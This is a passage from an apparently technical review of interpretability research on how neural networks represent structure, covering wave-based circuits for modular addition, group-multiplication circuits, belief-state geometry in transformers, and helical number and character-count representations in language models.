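| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.17 |

One frequency is enough to get every sum right, but the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong one, and this margin shrinks as *p* grows. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer gets the same low score.

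### The algorithm in a one-layer transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method in a one-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums for *p* = 113. The network memorised these examples early, but needed about 10,000 passes through the data before it could answer the sums it had not seen. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

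The trained network represents each number by cosines and sines at a few frequencies. Its attention heads and the layer of 512 units after them combine these waves using the identity

*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)*

where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, and the output weights turn the result into the score above. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each makes up for weaknesses in the others. At frequency 14, an answer eight places off scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one, but at frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.99. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

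Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and for 433 of the 512 units a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in activity. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions of hidden activity that carry the five waves made the network perform worse than random guessing.

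These ablations are good evidence that the network uses the waves. The group also found a sixth frequency in the network's representation of the input numbers that later layers hardly used. A linear probe would have found that frequency along with the others, without distinguishing the used from the unused.

Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, each used three or four frequencies, but the frequencies differed between networks. The task may therefore explain why the networks use waves, but the initial weights must help determine which ones. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also matters. The wave-based circuit formed while the network still relied on memorised answers, and weight decay then removed the memorised part. Without any such regularisation, the networks did not generalise. A derivation of the waves therefore has to include the size of the weights in its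 objective.

### Deriving waves from the margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, do this for a simpler network with a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit adds a weight for the first number to a weight for the second, squares the sum, and passes the result on to every candidate answer:

*score(c) = Σᵢ (uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))² wᵢ(c)*

The formula does not build in periodicity, since *uᵢ*, *vᵢ* and *wᵢ* can be any lists of *p* numbers. The objective is the margin, which is the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer on the sum where that lead is smallest. Doubling all the weights would multiply every lead by eight, so the group fixes the total size of the weights by requiring *Σᵢ ‖ωᵢ‖³ = 1*, where *‖ωᵢ‖* is the Euclidean length of the vector of all unit *i*'s weights.

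The theorem applies to networks with at least 4(*p* − 1) hidden units. In any such network with the largest possible margin, each active unit's three lists of weights are waves of the same frequency, and the phase of *wᵢ* is the sum of the phases of *uᵢ* and *vᵢ*. All (*p* − 1)/2 frequencies must appear in the network.

The proof begins with an easier problem, in which averages over all sums and all wrong answers replace the worst cases. The average lead is never smaller than the true margin, and it is simply the total of the contributions from individual units, so we can optimise one unit at a time. A unit's contribution is proportional to

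*Σⱼ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)*

where the hats denote the strength of each frequency in the unit's weights. Each term multiplies three strengths, whereas the limit on weights applies to the sum of their squares. This rewards concentration. Dividing the squared strength equally between two frequencies gives 2 × (1/2)^(3/2), or only 71 per cent of what one frequency would give.

The last step is to combine such units so that the correct answer leads by the same amount for every sum and all wrong answers score the same. The averages then equal the worst cases, so the solution to the easier problem also solves the original one. Any other network with the largest margin must have the same equalities, which require every frequency, as the example with *p* = 7 illustrates.

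The theorem identifies the optimal solution up to choices such as phases and how the computation is divided among units. It also describes the weights into and out of every unit, which shows that the units that display waves in an optimal network are the ones that compute the answer. It therefore goes further than the grid-cell derivations in showing whether the network uses the code.

It is less certain that training reaches a maximum-margin solution. An earlier theorem shows that the lowest-loss solutions approach the largest margin as the weight penalty shrinks to zero, but not that training finds them. The group's experiments suggest that it can. With *p* = 71 and 500 hidden units, gradient descent came close to the predicted margin, almost every unit had a single frequency, and all 35 frequencies appeared. A network with rectified units and an ordinary weight penalty gave similar results,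 although its units were less concentrated on single frequencies.

By then, Nanda's work had already identified the waves and Andrey Gromov had constructed a similar network by hand, so the theorem explains the waves but did not predict them. Morwani's group also constructed a network that gives correct answers without waves by storing each sum separately. That network needs 2*p*² units, or 10,082 for *p* = 71, whereas the network they trained had only 500. The construction therefore proves that a large network can do without waves, but not that the 500-unit network could have memorised the sums instead.

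*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) gives a different derivation, which starts from the fact that neither the order nor the grouping of numbers affects their sum. It argues that if a network learns these symmetries well enough, its representations of the numbers lie on a closed helix, a curve that winds around several circles at once. But the proof assumes that the representations already lie on a continuous closed curve, so much of the ring structure is assumed rather than derived. A network that had memorised all the sums would respect the same symmetries in its answers without having any such geometry.

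### Every frequency or only a few

Nanda's transformer used five of the 56 available frequencies, while Morwani's theorem requires all of them. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that networks with one hidden layer and a fixed input code learn every frequency. Networks learn only a few if they also have to learn an embedding (a representation of each input number) or if they have a second hidden layer, but the group doesn't know why.

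The weight penalty is one possible reason. In Morwani's derivation, a unit's output and its share of the weight limit both grow with the cube of its weights, so spreading the output over many frequencies uses no more of the limit. Morwani's group chose this way of measuring weights partly because the proof needs this property. With a learned embedding, each frequency's output depends on a product of three sets of weights, while ordinary weight decay penalises their squares. The penalty for an output *A* then grows as *A*^(2/3), and splitting the output equally between two frequencies raises the penalty by 26 per cent.

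A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that all the chosen frequencies are equally strong and that the total cost is fixed at 1. For *p* = 113, the correct answer's lead is:

| Frequencies | Cost grows as *A* | Cost grows as *A*^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Nanda's five | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| All 56 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

Using all 56 frequencies is best under the first cost, but using just the five is better than using all 56 under the second. An extra layer would have a similar effect to an embedding because both add a factor to the product. The calculation ignores most of what happens in a transformer, so it only makes this explanation plausible. If the explanation is right, changing how the weights combine reverses the prediction even though the task stays the same.

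The same difference appears in *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which compares networks for modular addition with a general theory of classifiers. According to that theory, a trained classifier spaces its classes as evenly as possible, which takes *p* − 1 dimensions. Morwani's solution has that many, because each of its (*p* − 1)/2 frequencies uses two dimensions. The networks in the 2026 paper have learned embeddings, and they represent the numbers on a circle in two dimensions instead.

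### A code with several periods

Encoding numbers with a few frequencies resembles encoding position with several grid modules. In the corridor of 60 spots, the remainders after division by 3, 4 and 5 identified every spot, which is an instance of the Chinese remainder theorem. 113 is prime, so it cannot be split into smaller factors in this way. But a wave of frequency 14 repeats about every 8.07 places, so it has nearly the same value at numbers eight apart. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of nearly equivalent numbers, and together the frequencies identify one. McCracken and colleagues call this scheme the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. Units with the same frequency and different phases correspond to the shifted cells of one module.

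The number of frequencies also follows the pattern of grid codes. McCracken's group proved that *m* randomly chosen frequencies give the correct answer a lead of more than δ*m* with probability at least ρ if

*m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)*

When *p* = 113, four frequencies are enough to give the correct answer an even chance of outscoring every other answer by a tenth of its own score. When *p* = 1,130, six are enough. The required number grows with the logarithm of *p*, so the range grows exponentially with the number of periods, as Fiete and colleagues found for grid modules. The number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically in trained networks with learned embeddings.

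The group originally expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever *p* has suitable factors. When *p* was 66 instead of a prime, networks did prefer frequencies that divide it, but they often learned only one of these alongside others that don't. The approximate version covers both cases. It is also very broad, because the group's central theorem about it holds for any unit whose response to the two numbers is a sum of waves. Once we know that the units are of this kind, it follows almost by definition that networks share the scheme. It is more informative that the units respond in waves at all and that so few frequencies are enough.

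### Clocks and pizzas

A network that uses waves can add the angles in more than one way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods in networks trained with *p* = 59. The "clock", which Nanda's group had described, multiplies cosines and sines to add the two angles. The "pizza" takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle.

On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 0 and 4, only closer to the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite. All three pairs add up to 4, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network therefore has to work out which line a midpoint is on, regardless of the side. Rectified units can do this easily, because it requires absolute values instead of products. The two methods give different scores:

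*clock: cos(w(a + b − c))*

*pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))*

The extra factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 5 and 11 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 4 and 10 modulo 12. The network needs circles at other frequencies to tell such sums apart. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 33 per cent accuracy, three gave 91 per cent, and all six gave 100 per cent.

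The architecture influenced which method the network learned. In a normal transformer, the attention weights depend on the input and can help multiply the waves. When Zhong's group held the attention constant, the network's scores depended strongly on *a* − *b*, as the pizza formula predicts, and with normal attention they depended on it much less. When the group blended the two kinds of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza method to the clock method as the share of normal attention increased, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. All the networks in this comparison were perfectly accurate, so the group could not use accuracy to tell which method a network used.

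Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and for deeper ones the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. These figures probably underestimate how common waves are, because the test required each of the four main directions in the embedding to match a single wave almost perfectly. A network that mixed two frequencies in the same directions would fail, and some of the embeddings that failed did look like curves that combine several waves.

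### One geometry or two methods

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock arises in practice. They start from the finding that the input to a first-layer unit is usually a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. If a unit has the same phase φ for both numbers, its input is

*cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ*

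The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. All units of that frequency therefore receive only the midpoint, whatever their phases, and the possible midpoints fill a disc. If the phases for *a* and *b* are independent, the units as a group receive each angle separately, and the possible inputs form a torus.

The group trained hundreds of networks and examined two that Zhong's group had published, a supposed clock and a pizza. In both published networks, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in these inputs for the frequencies they plotted. Only an architecture that kept the two embeddings side by side, without adding them or using attention, formed a torus.

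The unexplained one per cent of the variance could still matter, but McCracken's group had tested this more directly by replacing the activity of first-layer units with fitted waves in *a* and *b*. Under most training conditions, the networks, including transformers, stayed accurate. This is good evidence that the first layer doesn't need the clock's multiplication, although later layers of deeper transformers do contain waves in *a* + *b*. The test doesn't explain why the scores of Zhong's two networks depended so differently on *a* − *b*, because accuracy only measures which answer scores highest.

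Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all these networks belong to one family because the disc is a flattened torus. This similarity is weak because flattening discards information. For example, 5 + 11 and 2 + 8 coincide on the disc but not on the torus. In Marr's terms, the case for a shared solution is strongest at the computational level, where McCracken's group places its scheme, and weaker for the steps that carry out the solution.

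### From addition to multiplication

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that earlier analyses of multiplication modulo a prime had used the wrong waves. They had found networks using all frequencies at once, which made the solution seem messier than it is. With *p* = 7, the powers of 3, starting from exponent 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. If we label each number by its exponent, 2 has the label 2 and 4 has the label 4. Their product, 8, leaves the remainder 1, whose label is 0. Adding the labels 2 and 4 gives 6, which also leaves 0 after division by 6. Multiplying numbers thus amounts to adding their labels. When the numbers are put in the order of their labels, a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 uses only a few frequencies, and its units fall into clear groups. Theory was useful here for choosing the ordering, since the same code had looked disordered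 in another.

Both tasks are examples of group multiplication. A group is a set of operations in which any two can follow one another to give a third, and each can be undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group in which the order matters. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn such groups by assigning a matrix ρ to every element, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. Mathematicians call this a representation of the group, which is a different sense of the word from a neural representation. The score for a candidate *c* is then

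*trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))*

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and *c*⁻¹ undoes *c*. For rearrangements, we can use matrices of zeros and ones whose trace counts the objects left in place. If *c* is the correct answer, undoing it puts all five objects back and the trace is 5. Any other candidate leaves at most three in place. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so Nanda's algorithm is a special case.

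In a network trained on the 120 rearrangements, two of the six nontrivial basic matrix representations explained 85 per cent of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest of the scores did not hurt performance. Chughtai and colleagues found the same family of solutions across networks, but the choice of representations varied with the random seed and training settings.

Stander and colleagues disagreed in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). According to McCracken's group, they examined networks trained under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. One coset contains all rearrangements that move object 1 to place 3. A unit can detect that the answer belongs to this coset if, say, the first rearrangement moves object 1 to place 2 and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 3. Combining several such tests identifies the answer without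 multiplying whole matrices.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart because, in this example, whether a rearrangement belongs to a coset is one entry of its matrix of zeros and ones. A network that tests cosets would therefore also have activity that the matrix representation explains well, and removing that activity would damage the network whichever account is correct. Morwani's group extended its theorem to these rearrangements and proved that each unit's weights come from a single basic representation, but both methods can satisfy that condition, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

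Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) looked for a common account in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* and described what they call a ρ-set circuit. They tested their explanation with compact proofs, which use a proposed explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less work than checking every input. Accuracy is easy to measure directly here, since 120 rearrangements give only 14,400 pairs. The proof is useful as a test of the explanation, because an explanation that leaves out something the network relies on will usually give a weak guarantee. This standard is stricter than explained variance, although two different explanations could both meet it.

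## Next-token prediction: geometry predicted from the data source

Nanda's group found the waves for modular addition before Morwani's group derived them. For next-token prediction, the objective used to train language models, researchers instead derived the shape of a representation first, from the process that generates the training data, and then looked for that shape in a trained network.

### Belief states

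A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. To predict the next token as well as possible, the observer needs the probability of each hidden state given all the tokens so far. This list of probabilities is called the belief state, and nothing else about the past would improve the observer's prediction of any future token.

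One such process, called Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. In the version used here, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The state it arrives in then emits its own token (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. Bayes' rule gives the new belief η′ after a token *x*:

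*η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)*

Here *T⁽ˣ⁾* is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another and emitting *x*. The calculation has two steps. We first move the probabilities as the process would move, and then multiply each by the chance of the observed token and rescale them to add up to 1. If the first two tokens are A and B, this gives:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
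|---|---|---|---|
| Before any token | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After the next move, before its token | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the chance of B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| After A and B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The point starts in the centre, jumps most of the way to corner 1, and then crosses towards corner 2. Every token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, shifted towards that token's corner. The next token does the same to the copy, so the beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal.

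### A fractal predicted in advance

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) computed this fractal from the process alone. They then trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from Mess3 and fitted a linear probe to predict the three belief probabilities from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream. The probe recovered the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

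The fit improved gradually during training, as the network's predictions did. A probe fitted to 20 per cent of the sequences also worked on the other 80 per cent. When the group shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the probe mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activity. But the picture adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same fractal would appear if you plotted any accurate reading of the three probabilities.

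Grid-cell researchers knew the pattern they wanted and tried different targets and constraints until networks produced it. In the next-token prediction work, the objective was the training loss, and the shape followed from the process that generated the data, with nothing to adjust. Someone could therefore have drawn the shape without ever having looked inside a transformer.

But Mess3 cannot show that the network represents hidden states. With the probabilities above, the chance that the next token is A is 0.659 times the belief in state 1, plus 0.114, and the same formula gives B from state 2 and C from state 3. The next-token probabilities therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal, and the network has to produce these probabilities anyway.

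In the group's second process, belief states can differ even when next-token predictions are the same. The process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but an observer needs to remember it to predict the third. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.95) but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31).

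However, this geometry appeared only when the group combined the activity of all layers. The theory allows for this, since a network can discard a distinction before its output if the next token doesn't depend on it. But the theory doesn't specify where in the network to look, so researchers regain some of the freedom they had lost by fixing the objective.

### How attention changes the optimum

Bayes' rule takes one token at a time, and each update starts from the previous belief. An attention layer instead collects information from all earlier tokens at once and adds it up. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived what such a layer could compute instead:

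*r = π + Σₛ [P(current state | token s) − π]*

Here π is the belief before any token. Each token adds a correction, calculated as if it were the only token the observer had seen. In Mess3, the correction from a token *n* steps back is multiplied by (1 − 3*x*)ⁿ, where *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other states. In the example above, *x* is 0.05, so the correction shrinks to 0.85 of its size with each step.

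After A and B, the corrections are (0.439, −0.220, −0.220) for A and (−0.258, 0.517, −0.258) for B. Adding them to the starting belief gives (0.514, 0.630, −0.145), while Bayes' rule gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The sum has a negative "probability" for state 3, so the point lies outside the triangle.

In one-layer transformers, the activity after attention formed a fractal close to the one from this formula and different from the fractal of true beliefs. The next part of the network, which processes each position separately, then warped it into the fractal of true beliefs. In a normative explanation, the architecture is one of the constraints, and a theorist who left it out would predict the final geometry but not the intermediate one.

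The best test of the formula is how many attention heads a network needs. If *x* is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3*x* is negative. When *x* is 0.5, for example, the process always leaves its current state, so an A is evidence for state 1 now and against it one step later. The corrections therefore have to alternate in sign, but attention weights cannot be negative. As the theory predicts, networks with one head did not form the right geometry and made worse predictions. Networks with two heads succeeded by using one to add and the other to subtract.

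This derivation came partly after the observations, because Piotrowski and colleagues had already seen the unexpected fractal and the decay of the attention weights when they proposed that attention implements the formula. The formula then predicted other quantities they could check, and most of them matched. It fits best when each state emits its own token between 20 and 60 per cent of the time, and the fit gradually worsens outside that range. The formula does not explain how the later warping works.

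### One belief or several

Optimal prediction determines what information a network needs, but not how the network arranges it. Suppose there are two independent hidden processes with two states each, and the tokens so far imply state probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.6, 0.4) for the second. A network could store these separately, or it could store the probabilities of the four combined states, 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. Either version can be calculated from the other.

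Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such processes in *Transformers learn factored representations*. Each combination of the five processes' outputs was a single token, so the vocabulary didn't show that there were five processes. A joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions, and separate beliefs in only 10. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's activity, whereas a joint belief would need 135 to contain the same share. Networks large enough to represent the joint belief also kept the beliefs separate.

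The group then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer who can't tell which tokens are genuine ends up with interdependent beliefs about the five processes, so storing those beliefs separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activity to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With strong noise, they later expanded it into more dimensions, but with weak noise they stayed close to the separate form. Optimality alone would have predicted the wrong geometry for much of training, because the geometry the networks reached first depended on an inductive bias towards separate beliefs.

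Other researchers have extended the predictions to more complicated data. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) uses tokens from agents that respond to one another, and finds that trained transformers again keep a separate belief about each agent. Hiding one agent's tokens raised the number of dimensions the ideal belief needed from 8 to about 22, and the number the networks used rose from 16 to 27 on average. For data mixed from several sources, *the geometry of nonergodic composition* derives a shape for each source that grows as the context makes that source more likely, and reports finding this pattern in a transformer.

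### Does good prediction require a linear copy?

A recurrent network can't access earlier tokens, so it must carry everything relevant in its current activity to predict optimally. A transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens. In the process with the two random bits, it could predict the second bit without storing the first, then retrieve the first when it has to predict the third.

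Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, prove that a network can predict every next token perfectly even when the activity that reaches its output layer is not a belief state. They therefore add a second objective, predicting the token before a given piece of later text, and prove that a network that meets both perfectly does form belief states. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) has a similar aim but trains the network to predict its own next hidden state. Hu's theorem shows only that exceptions exist, so networks with ordinary training may still form belief states.

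The representation does not have to be linear either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the two-bit process perfectly, even though a linear probe cannot recover its belief geometry. The task therefore explains why the network contains the information, but training must explain why a linear probe can read it.

### Do networks use the belief they display?

The 2024 experiments did not test this, but Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did in *Pretty Linear Liars*, using the same trained Mess3 network. They fitted an ordinary linear probe, which reproduced the triangle almost perfectly. When they then altered the network's activity so that the probe would read a different belief, the network's predictions hardly changed.

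The problem was largely the probe. An ordinary probe weights each independent direction in the network's activity by its covariance with the belief divided by its variance. A direction with covariance 0.5 and variance 1 gets a weight of 0.5, while one with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001 gets a weight of 10. The smallest edit that changes the probe's reading then runs mostly along the second direction, even if the network doesn't use it. In the Mess3 network, more than 90 per cent of the probe's squared weight was on a direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which is probably rounding error.

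Ridge regression adds a constant to the variance before dividing. If the constant is 0.01, the two weights become 0.495 and 0.099. With a suitable constant, edits along the probe's directions changed the predictions mostly as Bayes' rule requires, and the remaining error was about a hundred times smaller than with the ordinary probe. But the ridge probe decoded beliefs much less accurately, and its triangle was visibly distorted.

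The distortion may arise because the output layer works with logarithms of probabilities, which are a nonlinear function of the beliefs. If so, the near-perfect fractal and the activity that controls the output are related but not identical. This experiment also can't distinguish beliefs from next-token probabilities, since the two are equivalent in Mess3.

Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent in a pair with the belief from a different sequence. This moved the network's predictions about 98 per cent of the way to those that the new belief implies. The result is good evidence that the network uses separate beliefs for those two agents, but the method did not work for every process they tried.

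Interventions on language models have had more limited success. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that editing a fine-tuned model's beliefs changed its recommendations only when the edit covered several layers and tokens. A probe could still read the beliefs in the upper layers, but editing them there did not change the recommendations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that a model's beliefs about the mean and spread of a series of numbers lie on curved surfaces. Moving the activity in a straight line to change one belief can therefore change the other too.

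### Language models and natural text

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes themselves, so the language models had probably never seen them. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about the hidden state with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the language models' activity predicted these beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did.

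When the group inserted a different belief at the last ten tokens, the prediction shifted to match it, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect. The part of the belief that determines the next token could alone account for the shift. The group also changed beliefs while keeping the next-token probabilities fixed. They could read the change in later layers, but did not establish that it affected later predictions. Researchers could test this cleanly with the two-bit process by swapping the stored first bit, which should leave the prediction of the second bit unchanged, and checking whether the prediction of the third reverses.

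*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. One model wrote the text while a hidden variable pushed its activity in one of eight directions. The variable could move only between neighbouring values on a ring. A smaller transformer trained on this text tracked the belief about the variable with an R² of 0.49. A control network reached 0.41 after training on text in which the variable could jump to any other value. Much of the fit therefore came from recognising the eight directions, which does not require learning the ring.

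The arrangement of the eight values is more specific evidence. In the first network, the true ring order fitted the average activities for these values better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, while in the control it did not stand out. The ring was not the dominant pattern, and Jerpelea did not test whether the network uses it.

Researchers don't know the hidden process behind ordinary text, so they can't calculate a shape in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity fills a triangle or a tetrahedron, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted upcoming tokens better than any single feature did. Only one of the five also responded well to steering, scoring 0.42 compared with 0.36 for a randomly assembled group of features.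 The corners of that triangle seem to stand for first, second and third person, but even in unedited text an evaluator could not reliably recognise the second-person corner.

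## Observed geometry in language models and its rival explanations

Researchers did not predict most of the shapes they have found in large language models. They found a curve or a circle first, then proposed a reason why the model would need it. Another explanation is that regularities in the training text produce these shapes, regardless of how the model uses them.

### Counting characters in a line

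Emails, source code and scanned articles often have lines of limited width, so a language model trained on them has to predict where lines end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) investigates how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line already has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". With a space before it and a full stop after it, the word takes up ten characters, so the model has to start a new line first. Tokens don't come with character counts, so the model must work them out.

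The group wrapped ordinary prose at many different widths and averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a curve that twists through six dimensions and looks like a helix in the first three. These six dimensions account for 95 per cent of the variance between the averages. A linear probe also recovers the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), so someone who used only the probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

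The curve helps the model compare the count with the width of earlier lines. An attention head makes such comparisons by applying weights to two lists of numbers, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. If the count *i* and the width *k* were single numbers, the result would be proportional to *ik*, which has no peak near the end of the line. Suppose instead that they lie on a circle at the angles ω*i* and ω*k*, and that the head's weights rotate the count by a further ωε. The comparison then gives

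*cos(ω(k − i − ε))*

which is largest when ε characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work in this way. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 would mean identical directions. After the head's weights have acted on them, the similarity reaches almost 1 for pairs in which the count is slightly smaller than the width.

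A head can respond the same way at two distances from the end of the line. One head responded similarly with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model adds together several heads with different offsets, and the sum differs between such distances. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

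The interventions are good evidence that the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's main directions from an early layer had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, the group replaced the average activity for 42 characters with that for other counts, and changing six dimensions was enough to change the model's decision to break the line accordingly. They also disrupted the prediction of the line break by inserting "@@" into the prompt. This string marks positions in lists of code changes, and some of the counting heads attend to it. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

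### Why the curve bends

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve's shape as a compromise between capacity and resolution. The model could give each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction, but this would use up much of the residual stream. A single direction would take up little room but put neighbouring counts too close together. We can see the compromise by limiting every code to a length of 1 and, for the circles, joining count 150 to count 1:

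| Code for 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Three circles, with one, two and three turns | 6 | 0.090 |
| Perpendicular directions | 150 | 1.41 |

The group's own toy model starts from the requirement that each count's representation should be similar to those of nearby counts and perpendicular to all others. The best five-dimensional approximation consists of waves, for the same reason as in the derivation from place-cell targets. Leaving out the fast waves produces ripples, so each count's representation is similar to those of its neighbours, opposed to those somewhat farther away, and slightly similar again to those beyond. Haiku's representations show the same ripples.

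However, the toy model assumes the similarities between nearby counts instead of deriving them from the task. In a related simulation, the group chose how many neighbours attract one another to match the error of probes fitted to Haiku. The argument therefore explains why the curve ripples given these similarities, but not why nearby counts are that similar or why the curve has six dimensions.

Resolution alone also doesn't explain how the heads can rotate the curve. Many strongly bent curves keep the counts apart, but most don't allow a single matrix to shift every count by the same amount. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a curve made of waves does allow this. Path integration imposed the same requirement on grid codes. The need to compare counts with widths may therefore explain more about the curve than the need to tell counts apart.

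In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) suggest, as a working hypothesis, that bending has another benefit. Later layers compute weighted sums of a representation, and if a curve passes through more dimensions, those sums can recover more functions of the same variable, such as its square as well as its value. Their main theorem shows that if similarity falls with distance in the same way everywhere along a concept, then equal steps in the concept become equal steps along the curve. This resembles the distance-preserving condition for grid cells, and like that condition, it describes a code without showing what the code is for.

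### The comparison with place cells

Gurnee's group also used a dictionary, a second network that rebuilds a model's activity from a small number of active features. Ten of its features each respond to a range of character counts, and the ranges widen towards the end of long lines. The group compares these features to place cells on a track. It compares the features that respond as the end of a line approaches to boundary cells, which fire at a certain distance from a wall.

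The resemblance to place cells is probably due in part to the dictionary method. Dictionary features cannot be negative, and work on similarity matching showed that nonnegative activity favours compact fields. Dictionaries of different sizes produced similar ranges, but all of them had this constraint. The residual stream does not, and it represents the character count as a continuous curve. An explanation of the model's "place cells" for characters may therefore be partly an explanation of the dictionary.

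### Helices and heuristics in arithmetic

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a similar shape for numbers in three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They describe the activity for a number *a* as a generalised helix with nine terms: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum such as *a′* + *b* and replaced its activity for *a′* with the activity the helix predicts for *a*. They then measured how much the score of the answer *a* + *b* rose. At the best layer, the helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activity for *a*, 6.13 for nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not have this effect. The principal components did better than the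 helix for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the model's representations of numbers have structure that the helix doesn't capture.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add numbers by the "clock" method known from small networks, although they could not isolate the step that multiplies the waves. They conjecture that models use this method because adding along a straight line would be less accurate, and they present preliminary evidence that GPT-J's linear representation is noisy. Their explanation is plausible, but they compare the helix with only one alternative.

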